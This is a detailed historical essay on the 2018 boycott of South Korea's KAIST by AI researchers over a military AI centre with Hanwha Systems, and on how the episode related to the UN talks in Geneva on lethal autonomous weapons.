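# The KAIST boycott and the 2018 UN talks in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapons

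## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons before April 2018

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. Since 2014 governments have met at the United Nations in Geneva to discuss whether to ban them, regulate them or leave them to existing law. In early April 2018, days before one of these meetings, more than 50 AI researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university that had opened a military AI centre with the arms company Hanwha Systems. By then most governments interested in the subject had taken a position.

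### The treaty and the consensus rule

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons because they cause soldiers needless suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. It had 125 parties in April 2018, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. The convention is mostly procedural, and its bans and restrictions are in five annexed protocols. According to *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, a guide from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), these cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. States agreed the laser protocol in 1995, before anyone had used such a weapon, and campaigners against autonomous weapons cite it as a precedent.

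Under Article 8 of the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980), any party may propose a new protocol. The UN Secretary-General then asks the other parties whether to hold a conference, and must call one if a majority of the parties, numbering at least eighteen, agrees. All states may attend. If the conference agrees on a text, the protocol enters into force six months after twenty states have consented to it, and it binds only the states that consent.

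That article does not mention consensus. The requirement comes from the parties' practice of deciding only when no state objects, which "allows a single country to block a proposal", according to Human Rights Watch's *Countering Consensus through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021). For example, the United Nations' *Final report* (2017) on that year's meeting of the parties records that they did not reach consensus on the chair's revised agenda and reverted to the August version. The parties applied the same rule to the expert group on LAWS, which had to adopt its reports by consensus. One government could therefore block a treaty at the end of negotiations, or years earlier by objecting to the sentence in a report that recommended negotiating one.

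A state can decline to join a protocol it dislikes, but the veto also lets it prevent other states from setting a standard under the CCW's name. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Angela Kane (2018), a former UN disarmament chief, contrasted this with the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority. She expected opponents of a treaty to resist any move to the Assembly because they would lose control of the issue there. They had a recent example in the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which a majority of states negotiated without the nuclear powers.

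### From informal meetings to a formal group

The Human Rights Council held the first UN debate on autonomous weapons in May 2013, and that November the CCW's parties agreed to take up the subject. Three informal meetings of experts followed. France chaired the first, which lasted four days in May 2014. By Kane's account, few countries had a national policy to present there. Germany chaired the other two. Ninety states attended in April 2015, and none said it was actively pursuing fully autonomous weapons, though Israel and the United States explicitly kept the option open. In April 2016, 94 states attended, and 14 of them called for a ban.

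These meetings could only discuss the issue, and their chairs wrote up the results on their own responsibility. But the 2016 meeting recommended a more formal process, and the parties agreed to one that December. Decision 1 in the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016) created a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), gave it ten days of meetings in 2017 and named Ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill of India as chair. The group was "open-ended", the UN's term for one in which any party could take part. Campaigners welcomed the step because earlier expert groups under the CCW had led to new protocols.

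Only five of the ten days took place. The president of the CCW's annual meeting postponed the April session to August and then cancelled it because the parties had not paid their dues. Brazil, which owed by far the most, had paid nothing since 2010. The GGE first met on 13–17 November 2017. According to Mary Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2018), 86 countries attended. Wareham, of Human Rights Watch, coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that seeks a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons. Her report is a participant's account, detailed but partisan.

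Gill wanted agreement on the problem before anyone discussed solutions, so expert panels took up much of the week. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems at the First and Second U.N. GGE Meetings* (Evans, 2018) lists David Shim of KAIST's robotics institute among the speakers on military effects, and reports that he proposed that such weapons include a way for people to find out why they had made a given decision. On Friday evening, states adopted a report that most of them thought unambitious. Gill told them that, speaking for his own country, he shared their disappointment.

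The parties then renewed the GGE's mandate for another ten days of meetings in 2018. In late December the CCW's officeholders announced that the first session would open on 19 February. In January, after checking the availability of rooms and funding, Gill postponed it to 9–13 April, with a second session on 27–31 August. If the February dates had held, the GGE would have been meeting in the week the KAIST centre opened, and no April session would have followed the boycott.

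### What counts as an autonomous weapon

States had not agreed on a definition of LAWS by 2018. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had suggested an approach to defining them in its statement to the first CCW meeting, *Autonomous weapons* (2014). Its *Views of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2016) gave the full wording, defining an autonomous weapon as any weapon with autonomy in its "critical functions", meaning that it can select targets (search for, detect, identify and track them) and attack them (use force against, damage or destroy them) without human intervention. Autonomy in other functions does not count, so a drone that flies itself but fires only on an operator's command falls outside the definition.

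The definition is deliberately broad and includes weapons that armed forces already use. The ICRC's examples were systems that shoot down incoming missiles and rockets, loitering munitions that search a wide area for a target, and torpedoes that wait under water. A person activates the weapon, and its sensors and software then select the target. The ICRC thought this breadth was useful because states could ask what makes a missile-defence system acceptable. Its answer was a set of limits: a single task, targets that are mostly objects, a confined area, a short period, and an operator who can switch the system off. A new weapon that lacks several of these limits is harder to predict, and therefore harder to use lawfully.

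Governments that owned such systems had an obvious reason to want a narrower definition, since a ban based on the broad one might cover their own weapons. Some proposed separating "highly automated" weapons from truly "autonomous" ones, although many technical experts told the ICRC that there is no clear line between the two. Ray Acheson, who reports on the talks for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, suspected in *What we talk about when we talk about autonomous weapons* (2016) that some delegations wanted a definition so futuristic that it would never cover anything they might build.

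The quarrel continued in November 2017, when Brazil, Ireland and Switzerland resisted efforts to confine the discussion to future technology. Brazil and Ireland also objected to the word "lethal", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 5, No. 3*, arguing that the laws of war protect buildings as well as lives. Switzerland suggested that states could discuss the weapons without the narrow definition a treaty might need. Much of the disagreement was about timing. A Russian law professor on one of the panels argued that states were not ready for a binding instrument while they lacked a definition. The Campaign replied, in effect, that treaty negotiations are for settling exact definitions. The group provisionally settled on a characterisation only in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), and it is based on much the same functions: identifying, selecting and engaging a target.

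### Meaningful human control

Campaigners preferred to focus on the human role. Their standard, "meaningful human control", requires a person to really control the choice of targets and each individual attack. Acheson reported that at the 2016 meeting Richard Moyes of the British organisation Article 36 divided it into four elements: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user about the aim, the technology and the setting; timely human judgement, with the chance to intervene; and accountability.

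People control a weapon when they design it and again when they decide to deploy it. The hard question is whether that is enough if nobody controls the moment at which it picks a target and fires. The ICRC left this open in 2016. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Retaining human control of weapons systems* (2018), a briefing note for delegates to the April session, argued that it is not enough, because international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, gives commanders duties for each attack that they cannot fulfil through choices an engineer made years before.

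The Campaign argued for a ban in two steps. It defined a lethal autonomous weapon as one that identifies, selects and applies force to targets without meaningful human control, then asked for a CCW protocol that would require such control over every attack. No weapon that fits the definition could meet the requirement, so the protocol would prohibit the whole class. This approach was diplomatically attractive because nearly all of the roughly 90 countries in the debate had already accepted that people must keep some form of control over the use of force, and the Campaign could present a ban as a way to put that position into law.

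The equivalence holds only under the Campaign's definition. Under the ICRC's broader one, the same protocol would regulate autonomous weapons but ban only some of them. The briefing note itself allows a system to direct force at specific objects by sensor and algorithm if a commander has identified the target and controls the attack as a whole. A rule about attacks also covers only use, whereas the Campaign wanted to outlaw development and production too. States also agreed less about "human control" than they appeared to. The United States spoke of "appropriate levels of human judgment" and rejected any single standard, which leaves each government to decide what is appropriate.

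### The camps on the eve of the session

Twenty-two states had called for a ban by April 2018. Pakistan was the first, in May 2013, and Uganda the most recent, on 17 November 2017. Thirteen were Latin American: Argentina, Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Costa Rica, Cuba, Ecuador, Guatemala, Mexico, Nicaragua, Panama, Peru and Venezuela. The others were Algeria, Egypt, Ghana, the Holy See, Iraq, Pakistan, the State of Palestine, Uganda and Zimbabwe. The Non-Aligned Movement, with more than 100 members, had also asked for new binding law. None of the 22 was among the six countries that the Campaign named as developing and using weapons with decreasing human control: the United States, China, Israel, South Korea, Russia and the United Kingdom. The talks worked by consensus, so any of these six could block a ban.

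In November 2017, France and Germany proposed a compromise, a political declaration followed by a code of conduct. States can endorse a declaration without taking on any legal duty. Belgium, Spain, Switzerland and the European Union supported the idea. France and Germany argued that it was too early to prohibit weapons that did not yet exist. Several non-aligned countries answered that the CCW had prohibited blinding lasers before they existed.

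Israel, Russia, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States opposed a ban outright, and the last two said it was "too early" for one. Their opposition rested on the view that existing humanitarian law already covers any new weapon and only needs to be applied well. The main tool would be the national weapons review, a legal check on new weapons that a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires of its parties. Evans records that Finland, Sweden, Israel, the United Kingdom and the United States favoured such reviews. Brazil thought them insufficient. The ICRC supports them but conceded that few states carry them out and that a weapon which adapts its own behaviour is very hard to test in advance.

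China does not fit clearly into any of these groups. Evans places it among the supporters of a prohibition, but it is not on the Campaign's list of 22. It told the December 2016 conference that it saw a need for a new international instrument. Eleven months later, Wareham counted it, with Japan, Latvia, Russia, South Korea and the United States, among the states that opposed any action at that stage. Evans describes the same six states more mildly, saying they did not want to consider tangible outcomes yet.

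### The Campaign's demands and the researchers' letters

The Campaign, which dates from April 2013, sent 35 people to the April session. The CCW accepts working papers only from states, so campaigners relied on speeches, lunchtime briefings and their own handouts. Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Five years of campaigning, CCW continues* (2018) asked each government to come ready to do the following:

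- describe the key characteristics of LAWS, starting from the absence of meaningful human control over the critical functions;
- identify the points in a weapon's design and use at which people exercise that control;
- call for negotiations on a legally binding instrument, and resist anything weaker.

The last demand was aimed at France and Germany. The Campaign wrote that proposals such as theirs lacked "moral and logical coherence" and showed mainly a wish to be seen doing something. The Campaign wanted the parties to adopt a negotiating mandate at their annual meeting in November 2018 and to finish a treaty by the end of 2019, in another forum if the CCW could not do so. The April session could not deliver any of this because it would take no formal decisions, and its discussions would feed into a report for November. The Campaign could realistically hope only for more governments to join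 the list that week, as Wareham (2018) wrote in *Time is running out*, her editorial for the opening day.

In 2015, at a leading AI conference, nearly 4,000 AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter warning that autonomous weapons could become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". The signatories wrote that most researchers had no interest in building such weapons and did not want others to tarnish the field by building them. In August 2017, the month of the cancelled GGE session, 116 robotics and AI figures, including Elon Musk, wrote directly to the CCW's parties. They urged governments to double their efforts at the November meeting and offered technical advice. As far as Kane knew in May 2018, nobody had taken up the offer.

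A third round of letters was published on 6 November 2017, a week before the GGE opened. More than 120 Australian experts and more than 135 Canadian ones asked their prime ministers to back a ban. Wareham dates serious press interest in the session from that day. Neither Australia nor Canada joined the states calling for a ban, and the states in Geneva renewed their old mandate. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, who presented the two letters at the Campaign's briefing in Geneva, organised the KAIST boycott five months later. Unlike the earlier letters, which appealed to governments and to the profession at large, the boycott targeted one university, and its signatories could withhold their own collaboration.

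## How the boycott was timed to the Geneva meeting

KAIST and Hanwha Systems opened their Research Center for the Convergence of National Defense and Artificial Intelligence on 20 February 2018. KAIST, formerly the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, is a state-run research university. Hanwha Systems is the defence electronics business of one of South Korea's largest conglomerates. The boycott began on 4 April, five days before the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) met in Geneva.

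### The centre and the first report of it

KAIST's own announcement listed four projects, which New Atlas' *South Korea establishes research center to develop autonomous weapons* quoted soon afterwards:

- command and decision systems based on AI;
- navigation algorithms for very large unmanned undersea vehicles;
- "smart" aircraft training systems;
- software to track and recognise objects.

Jun (2018) covered the opening for the Korea Times in *Hanwha, KAIST to develop AI weapons*. A Hanwha official listed the same four tasks and said the partners wanted to finish them by the end of the year. Twenty-five KAIST researchers would take part. But Jun opened the article by describing the partners as "joining the global competition to develop autonomous arms", and that phrase spread internationally.

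Jun then described AI arms in general as weapons that would search for and eliminate targets without human control. Jun's examples were a missile that adjusts its own speed and altitude and detects enemy radar, an unmanned submarine and an armed quadcopter. Jun did not write that the centre would build any of these, but a hurried reader could easily think so because the examples came directly before the list of the centre's tasks. The South China Morning Post reprinted the article under the headline *Project launched at Korean institute to develop AI weapons*, and this was the headline that reached Toby Walsh, the boycott's organiser.

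### Two private enquiries

On 5 March Mary Wareham wrote to South Korea's foreign minister, Kang Kyung-wha, on behalf of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), with copies to the country's ambassador in Geneva and to KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin. She quoted KAIST's announcement and singled out two of the four projects, the command systems and the object tracking. She asked for clarification about their "weaponization" and about reports that the centre intended to develop fully autonomous weapons.

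She then asked Kang to "address this issue" at the GGE's April session in Geneva and explain how South Korea thought people could keep meaningful human control over the selection of targets and over individual attacks. The Campaign also wanted a national law against fully autonomous weapons and South Korean support for a treaty, and it offered to meet the delegation during the session. So campaigners had connected the KAIST centre with the April talks a month before the boycott.

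KAIST had taken part in those talks before. In her letter, Wareham reminded Kang that a KAIST representative had given a presentation at the CCW's 2016 meeting, and she linked to slides by David Shim. Shim, a robotics researcher (not the university's president, Shin), spoke again at the GGE in November 2017.

Walsh made his own enquiry at about the same time. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed the boycott letter, told Hsu in *Boycott Threat Terminated 'Killer Robot' Project* that Walsh and the Campaign had both written to KAIST's president and that, as far as he knew, neither had received an answer. By Russell's account, Walsh waited two weeks, then proposed a boycott and began asking researchers to sign. This fits what Walsh told Times Higher Education in *Korean university warned of boycott over ‘killer robot’ fears* (2018), that he had been seeking clarity since early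 March.

### The open letter

Walsh, Williams and colleagues released their *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST*, dated March 2018, on Wednesday 4 April. They declared that they would "boycott all collaborations with any part of KAIST" until Shin gave assurances, "which we have sought but not received", that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control. They would not visit the university, host its staff or contribute to any research project that involved it.

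The boycott covered every department of the university, but Shin could end it with a one-sentence statement. The signatories did not ask KAIST to close the centre, break with Hanwha, give up military research or let anyone inspect its work. They presumably wanted a demand that KAIST could accept quickly. The wording also suited their larger purpose, because a leading university would be publicly adopting the Campaign's standard if it agreed.

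Some colleagues thought the threat of a boycott was excessive. Crowder (2018) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology considered boycotting a whole university over one laboratory "a bit extreme". Crowder accepted that Arkin might be right, but doubted that anything milder would slow the development of the weapons when the UN talks were likely to achieve so little. Russell told Hsu that he usually has misgivings about boycotts, but thought this one was appropriate because AI researchers had already publicly shown broad agreement on the issue.

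The published list has 57 names from 30 countries, if Hong Kong and Taiwan count separately. It includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Jürgen Schmidhuber, three of the best-known deep learning researchers, but nobody from a South Korean institution. Most newspapers wrote "more than 50", and *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) gives 50. The organisers referred to 56 signatories when they ended the boycott. They did not explain the number, but they may have left out Walsh as the organiser. The better figure is 57, because both published copies of the letter carry the same 57 names.

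### KAIST's reply and the end of the boycott

After a month of silence, Shin answered within a day. Times Higher Education included his denial in its article of 4 April, and its follow-up, *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off* (2018), reported that KAIST made the denial after the magazine's reporter got in touch. The Reuters story *Scientists threaten to boycott South Korean university over AI weapons*, published by Global News, reported that KAIST responded within hours of the announcement. The Korea Herald's *Korea’s KAIST rebuts global boycott* dated the public statement to Thursday 5 April. Time zones probably explain most of the difference. If the magazine's version is right, a journalist's inquiry about the letter was enough to get an answer, possibly before the letter was published.

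Shin wrote that he was "saddened" by the boycott and that KAIST had no intention of developing "lethal autonomous weapons systems and killer robots". He also promised that KAIST would not conduct research "counter to human dignity including autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control". This promise met the signatories' demand in nearly their own words. It went slightly further by covering the whole university, when they had asked only about the centre.

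Shin's description of the centre was less satisfactory. He said it would develop algorithms for logistics, unmanned navigation and aviation training, and that KAIST's part was to educate researchers and give advice. He did not mention the command systems or the object tracking, both of which Wareham had asked about a month earlier. KAIST did name these projects to Reuters, so it was not hiding them. Shin's only further assurance, that the research did "not target individual attacks", left open whether a weapon might one day use the tracking software.

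Walsh saw some of these gaps. He told Reuters that KAIST had made "two significant concessions", on autonomous weapons and on human control, but that he could not see how anyone would control an unmanned submarine under the sea and out of contact. *AI Experts Threaten to Boycott a University* (Meyer, 2018) reported that he told CNN he still had "a few question marks" but that KAIST had broadly responded appropriately. He wanted to consult the other signatories before calling off the boycott. In the meantime, KAIST emailed them its position, and it told the Korea Herald that some had written back with thanks.

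The boycott ended on Monday 9 April, the day the GGE session opened. Conn (2018) added the closing press release under that date to *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute*, an article for the Future of Life Institute. TRT World's *AI researchers end ban after S Korean university says no* reports that Walsh announced the end on Monday, and Sohn's *AI experts call off boycott of KAIST* reports that KAIST confirmed it the same day. Two sources seem to disagree. Crowder's article reporting the end is dated 6 April, but it refers to "this week's UN meetings", so Crowder must have written or updated that passage after the weekend. TechCentral.ie's *Killer robot boycott ends* (2018) dates the researchers' statement to Tuesday but gives 9 April as the day the boycott ended.

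The boycott had lasted five days. Walsh called it "an overnight success" in a statement to New Atlas, and it did succeed in getting an answer from KAIST. But it did not end the university's military work. On the day Shin issued his statement, KAIST also said that it would continue its defence research and its cooperation with Hanwha, according to *Global AI experts boycott KAIST over 'killer robots'* (Park, 2018). Russell thought Shin's declaration was the best the signatories could hope for unless KAIST repudiated the contract, and said that many of them wanted to keep watching the university to see whether the declaration meant anything.

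The Korea Times (2018) reported that KAIST had created an ethics subcommittee within its AI institute by June. In 2019 it took on a seven-year Future Defense Artificial Intelligence Research Center, partly intended to draw able people into defence technology. Neither step broke KAIST's promise, which had never covered all military AI.

### The objection about the newspaper's wording

The signatories took their account of the centre from the Korea Times, introducing it with "It has been reported that" and quoting the phrase about joining the competition for autonomous arms. One could object that more than fifty eminent scientists threatened to boycott a university over a journalist's opening sentence, when KAIST's actual list contained a navigation program, a training system and two pieces of software that might have many uses.

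The press made matters worse. Meyer wrote in Fortune that, according to local news, the project would create software for missiles, unmanned submarines and armed quadcopters by the end of 2018. This combined Jun's general examples with the Hanwha official's deadline for the four tasks. Times Higher Education also presented the submarines and quadcopters as projects that Korean media had attributed to the centre. In their closing press release, the organisers merged two separate sentences of Jun's, which made it appear that KAIST was joining the competition by developing weapons that would kill without human control. Walsh had also told Times Higher Education that, according to his information, the centre had "four autonomous weapons projects", one of them a submarine. There were four projects, and one did concern a submarine, but KAIST had not described any of them as a weapon.

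The organisers were careless about Hanwha as well. They cited its record on cluster munitions in objecting to the centre, and noted that Norway had excluded Hanwha from its national pension fund on ethical grounds. A Hanwha Systems spokesman told Park that the munitions came from a different company, Hanwha Corporation, which heads the group. This is a fair correction, although a boycotter might not care much which company in the group made them. The closing press release also called the SGR-A1, a sentry robot, "a fully autonomous weapon". New Atlas had written in February that the sentry robots on South Korea's northern border reportedly could not fire without human approval.

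The objection can be partly answered, because the wording may not have been the newspaper's. Park, writing in April for the same paper, attributed the claim about the competition for autonomous arms to a press release by the two partners. Park was defending a colleague's story, so this is not independent confirmation. Hanwha's chief executive, Chang Si-kweon, had also spoken in February of combining AI with existing "weapons systems". KAIST's own notice, as Wareham quoted it, was much blander, but KAIST had taken it off its website by the time of the boycott, for reasons Park could not establish. After the boycott began, KAIST also described Hanwha Systems, a maker of guided weapons and electronic warfare systems, as an "IT firm".

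The real projects were relevant to the signatories' worry. The Red Cross's definition of an autonomous weapon includes searching for, identifying and tracking targets, and software that recognises and tracks objects could perform those functions. Whether it would do so depended on what the centre connected it to, which KAIST could have clarified in March. The reports therefore justified a question, and a month without an answer justified asking it more forcefully, but neither justified the open letter's flat statement that KAIST "looks to accelerate the arms race".

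### How far Geneva explains the date

Walsh had the Geneva meeting in mind. He and his colleagues opened their argument by noting that the UN was discussing autonomous weapons, and in a background note they mentioned that the GGE would meet again in April. In the press release of 4 April, which Conn quoted, Walsh hoped that the boycott would "add urgency" to the UN talks opening the following Monday. A day later he told Reuters that KAIST's reply would add weight to the talks.

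Wareham lists Walsh under Human Rights Watch in the Campaign's delegation for the April session, and Noel Sharkey, another signatory, under the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. Wareham's round-up of press coverage includes a 5 April Guardian article by Walsh on saving the world from killer robots. The Campaign released a short animated film on the same subject that day. Walsh had taken the same approach before, with the Australian and Canadian letters of November 2017.

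The release date was also planned. Times Higher Education reports that the letter was "scheduled for release on 4 April". The text is dated March, which suggests that someone waited for a suitable day to release it.

Yet the boycott would make sense even without the meeting. The partners opened their centre in February, and Walsh wrote to KAIST in early March. He waited two weeks, until about 20 March, and then had to write a letter and collect signatures in 30 countries, which might well have taken until the end of the month. If so, the letter was ready only a few days before it appeared, leaving little time in which he could have held it back. KAIST could also have prevented the boycott by replying in March with the assurance it gave in April. This makes it hard to believe that the boycott was mainly a device for the talks.

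The overlap was also partly due to the UN's calendar. The GGE already had its April dates when the centre opened, so the dispute over the Korean laboratory cannot have influenced the choice of dates.

The end of the boycott is harder to interpret. Walsh called it off on the first morning of the meeting, as his own conditions required, although he had a reason to continue until Friday if he wanted the dispute to be unresolved while the delegates met. But KAIST's public promise of meaningful human control was also useful to campaigners in Geneva that week, perhaps more useful than an ongoing dispute, so the early end is only weak evidence against deliberate timing.

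According to the documents, the organisers set a date for releasing the letter, the date fell five days before the session, and Walsh hoped the boycott would affect the talks. It is reasonable to infer that he chose the date because of the session, although he told the press what the boycott might do for the talks without saying that he had timed it for them. The Geneva meeting was probably the reason for the release date, but the decision to boycott at all had more to do with Shin's silence.

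The Campaign's role in the timing is even less certain. Wareham asked Kang to address KAIST at the April session, so she planned to raise the matter in Geneva regardless of what Walsh did. She later wrote that the boycott had attracted press interest before the meeting. But she attributed the letter to "artificial intelligence experts", and Russell said that Walsh had written to KAIST "in his individual capacity". Walsh worked closely with the Campaign, so it may have helped choose the day, but that would be a guess.

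## How campaigners and governments used the episode, 9–13 April 2018

The clearest use of the episode on record came on Monday 9 April, the day Toby Walsh called off the boycott, when Human Rights Watch described it to the governments meeting in Geneva. The GGE session opened with a general exchange of views, in which non-governmental organisations could also speak. Human Rights Watch began by calling it "appropriate and useful" that the issue had made headlines the week before, and gave KAIST as its first example.

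### The Human Rights Watch statement

The second example was Google, where thousands of employees had protested against an AI project with the US military. Human Rights Watch presented both cases as the latest signs of the "revulsion and repugnance" that fully autonomous weapons provoke, and asked delegates to remember that feeling during the week's technical discussions. It said there were legal, technical and security reasons to reject the weapons, but that the moral ones "trump all".

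It then connected revulsion to law through the Martens Clause, a provision in many treaties on war that appeals to humanity and the public conscience. It argued that the CCW's parties should take the clause into account and turn it into a specific rule on autonomous weapons. It also argued that they should agree in November to start formal negotiations, and should conclude a sixth protocol banning the weapons by the end of 2019.

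Human Rights Watch described the boycott slightly inaccurately, writing that the experts had told KAIST they would boycott it "if the institute engaged in" developing such weapons. In the open letter, which Crowder quoted, the researchers declared a boycott that would last until KAIST's president gave assurances. Human Rights Watch thus presented a boycott already in force as a warning about future conduct, which is easier to defend to diplomats.

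Human Rights Watch also told delegates that KAIST had "immediately clarified" its position. KAIST answered the boycott within a day, but for a month before that it had not replied to private enquiries, including one from Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch. The statement did not mention that KAIST intended to keep working with Hanwha. It also did not mention that Walsh was a member of Human Rights Watch's own delegation, which delegates weighing the boycott as a sign of public feeling might have wanted to know. Human Rights Watch described the centre more carefully than the boycotters had. It referred only to AI projects with a military manufacturer and did not claim that KAIST had set out to build autonomous weapons.

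### The comparison with Google

The Google project was Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse images from drones. Davey (2018) reports in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an update for the Future of Life Institute, that more than 3,100 Google employees signed a letter in early April asking the company to cancel its part in the project. They feared that the technology could later fly drones or launch weapons, and they did not want Google in the "business of war".

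Maven's image analysis and KAIST's object-tracking software are not weapons in themselves, and in both cases the protesters worried about what the military might connect them to. But the Google employees objected to military work in general at least as much as to autonomy. Human Rights Watch cited their protest as evidence of revulsion at autonomous weapons before anyone had established that Maven involved them. It treated whether Maven could lead to such weapons as an open question, telling delegates that Google had been asked to clarify this. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had made that request in a letter of 13 March.

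The KAIST letter is better evidence because its signatories objected specifically to autonomous weapons. But they accused KAIST of speeding up an arms race, which is a security objection, and Human Rights Watch had just ranked international security below the moral objections. Many signatories may well have felt revulsion too, though 57 researchers who answered a colleague's appeal are a small and self-selected part of the public.

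The Google employees eventually achieved more than the KAIST boycotters. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities 2018* (2021), Google agreed in June to end its participation in Maven and promised not to "design or deploy" AI for use in weapons. KAIST kept both its centre and its partner. The outcomes differed partly because the employees had asked their company to give up a project, while the boycotters had asked only for an assurance. In the report's opening message, Wareham counted the technology workers among the year's "powerful new allies". KAIST appears in one bullet point, in a list of national campaigning successes.

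### What the Martens Clause can support

Fyodor Martens, a Russian diplomat, proposed the clause at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899 to break a deadlock over the powers of occupying armies. Its modern version is in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Under the clause, soldiers and civilians in cases no treaty covers are still protected by international law based on custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". The CCW refers to the clause in its preamble, which does not create binding rules but can affect how states interpret the rest of the treaty.

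Lawyers disagree about how much the clause requires. Human Rights Watch (2018) set out three readings in a longer report that August:

- The clause only reminds states that customary law still applies where treaties are silent.
- Humanity and public conscience are legal standards of their own, and a weapon that conflicts with either is unlawful.
- They are guides for interpreting rules whose meaning is in doubt, which was the view of the jurist Antonio Cassese.

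Human Rights Watch found the first reading unsatisfactory because that reading makes two of the clause's three terms redundant. But Human Rights Watch did not insist on the second reading, and concluded that the clause at least gives states factors to consider. It also quoted the ICRC, which in 2018 acknowledged the debate over whether the clause is a binding standard or an ethical guideline.

The April statement to delegates made the stronger claim that, under the clause, weapons contrary to humanity and public conscience "should not be developed". The clause does not mention developing weapons, and only the second reading comes close to supporting this claim. The case for a treaty does not depend on that reading and may be stronger without it, because a new ban would be less necessary if the clause already outlawed autonomous weapons. Even if the clause is only a moral guideline, it gives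 states a reason to write a specific rule, as they did for blinding lasers. During the debate over those lasers in the 1990s, the ICRC appealed to the "conscience of humanity", and the European Parliament used the clause's own terms when it urged states to ratify the ban.

A more serious difficulty is deciding what the public conscience is. In its August report, Human Rights Watch looked for it in the opinions of the public and governments. It gave experts' statements more weight than polls, because experts have usually thought about the issue for longer and poll answers depend on how questions are worded. By that standard, the KAIST letter is some evidence of the public conscience.

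But other experts disagreed with the boycotters, and some spoke to the GGE that Thursday. The United Nations' *Chair's summary of the discussion* (2018) includes the remarks of Mary Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot teaching at Duke University. She expected autonomous weapons to distinguish between targets far better than people do, provided engineers solved the existing problems of computer perception. Viacheslav Pshikhopov, a Russian roboticist, asked whether it was better to let a human operator make a fatal mistake or to use "smart" weapons that would kill fewer people. The Belgian philosopher Dominique Lambert argued instead that formal processes could not replace ethical decisions and that nobody can hold a machine accountable.

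Polls would have given Human Rights Watch better evidence than the boycott did. A 2013 survey it cited in August found that 55 per cent of Americans, and 73 per cent of those on active military duty, opposed the trend towards using autonomous weapons. In December 2018, Ipsos found that 61 per cent of respondents across 26 countries were opposed, as were 74 per cent in South Korea. Governments were more divided, and their opinions also count under Human Rights Watch's own test.

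The last step, turning public conscience into a negotiating mandate, depended on those governments. Human Rights Watch told them that more states had spoken that day for a binding instrument and a ban than for any other concrete outcome. Pytlak's (2018) summary of the day in *One coin, two sides*, a newsletter for delegates, makes this plausible. But the CCW works by consensus, so having the most speakers in favour could not secure a mandate.

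Human Rights Watch used the Campaign's argument that a ban and a requirement for meaningful human control are "two sides of the same coin" to try to narrow the gap. But *Autonomous control is human control*, an article on the ICRC's blog, argues that a commander can exercise meaningful control by technical as well as human means. On that view, a government could accept the requirement and keep its autonomous weapons.

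### The Campaign's press work

Apart from this statement, campaigners made little documented use of KAIST during the week. On 9 April Wareham and Richard Moyes of Article 36 briefed the association of UN correspondents in Geneva, though Wareham does not record whether they discussed the boycott. Their press release that day, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *New Treaty Needed to Ban Killer Robots* (2018), names South Korea among the countries developing weapons with decreasing human control but does not mention KAIST. Wareham also left KAIST out of her editorial for delegates.

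The Campaign had another chance to raise the KAIST episode at its lunchtime event on Monday. The guest speaker was Johan Henrik Andresen, who chaired the ethics council of Norway's government pension fund. The fund had excluded Hanwha, KAIST's partner, so Andresen could have spoken about the company with some authority. The event was about defining autonomous weapons, and Wareham gives no details of what he said.

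In her June report on the session, she assessed the boycott call in one sentence, writing that it "attracted media interest in the lead-up to the meeting". The press list at the end of the report supports this. Of nearly sixty items in English, seven have headlines about the boycott or the Korean "killer robots" that prompted it, including stories from CNN, the BBC, Newsweek and The Times. Five appeared on 4 or 5 April and the other two on 9 April. Danish, Dutch and German outlets also covered the story.

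After the opening day, no English headline on the list is about KAIST. Journalists kept covering the talks but had moved on to the general question of a ban. Even on 9 April, AFP's *UN reopens talks on defining 'killer robots'* (2018) referred only to growing concern in "the private sector and academia". In the same story, Moyes conceded that the April meeting would probably not produce anything concrete. The boycott therefore helped bring the subject into the news just before the session, which is roughly the modest claim Wareham made for it.

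### What delegates made of it

The written summaries do not record any government mentioning KAIST. The chair Amandeep Singh Gill's twelve-page summary of the week does not refer to the university, the boycott or Google. In her account of Monday, Pytlak repeated two other points from the Human Rights Watch statement, the one about the coin and a complaint that some of the states urging caution were rushing to develop the technology, but not its reference to KAIST. KAIST is also absent from her state-by-state account of the debate on definitions, *Still in pursuit of the unizonk* (Pytlak, 2018), and from her closing editorial, *Choices* (Pytlak, 2018).

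Wareham had asked South Korea in March to address the KAIST centre at this session. The South Korean delegation spoke on Monday, and Pytlak's summary of its remarks does not mention the centre either.

Governments may have raised the boycott without the summaries recording it. Pytlak warned that her accounts were not exhaustive, and Gill rarely named the countries behind the views he reported. Delegates may also have discussed the boycott informally, and campaigners, who met delegates from more than fifty countries that week, could easily have brought it up. But if a government had based an argument on the boycott in the formal debate, Pytlak would probably have noticed, since she was writing for the Campaign's side.

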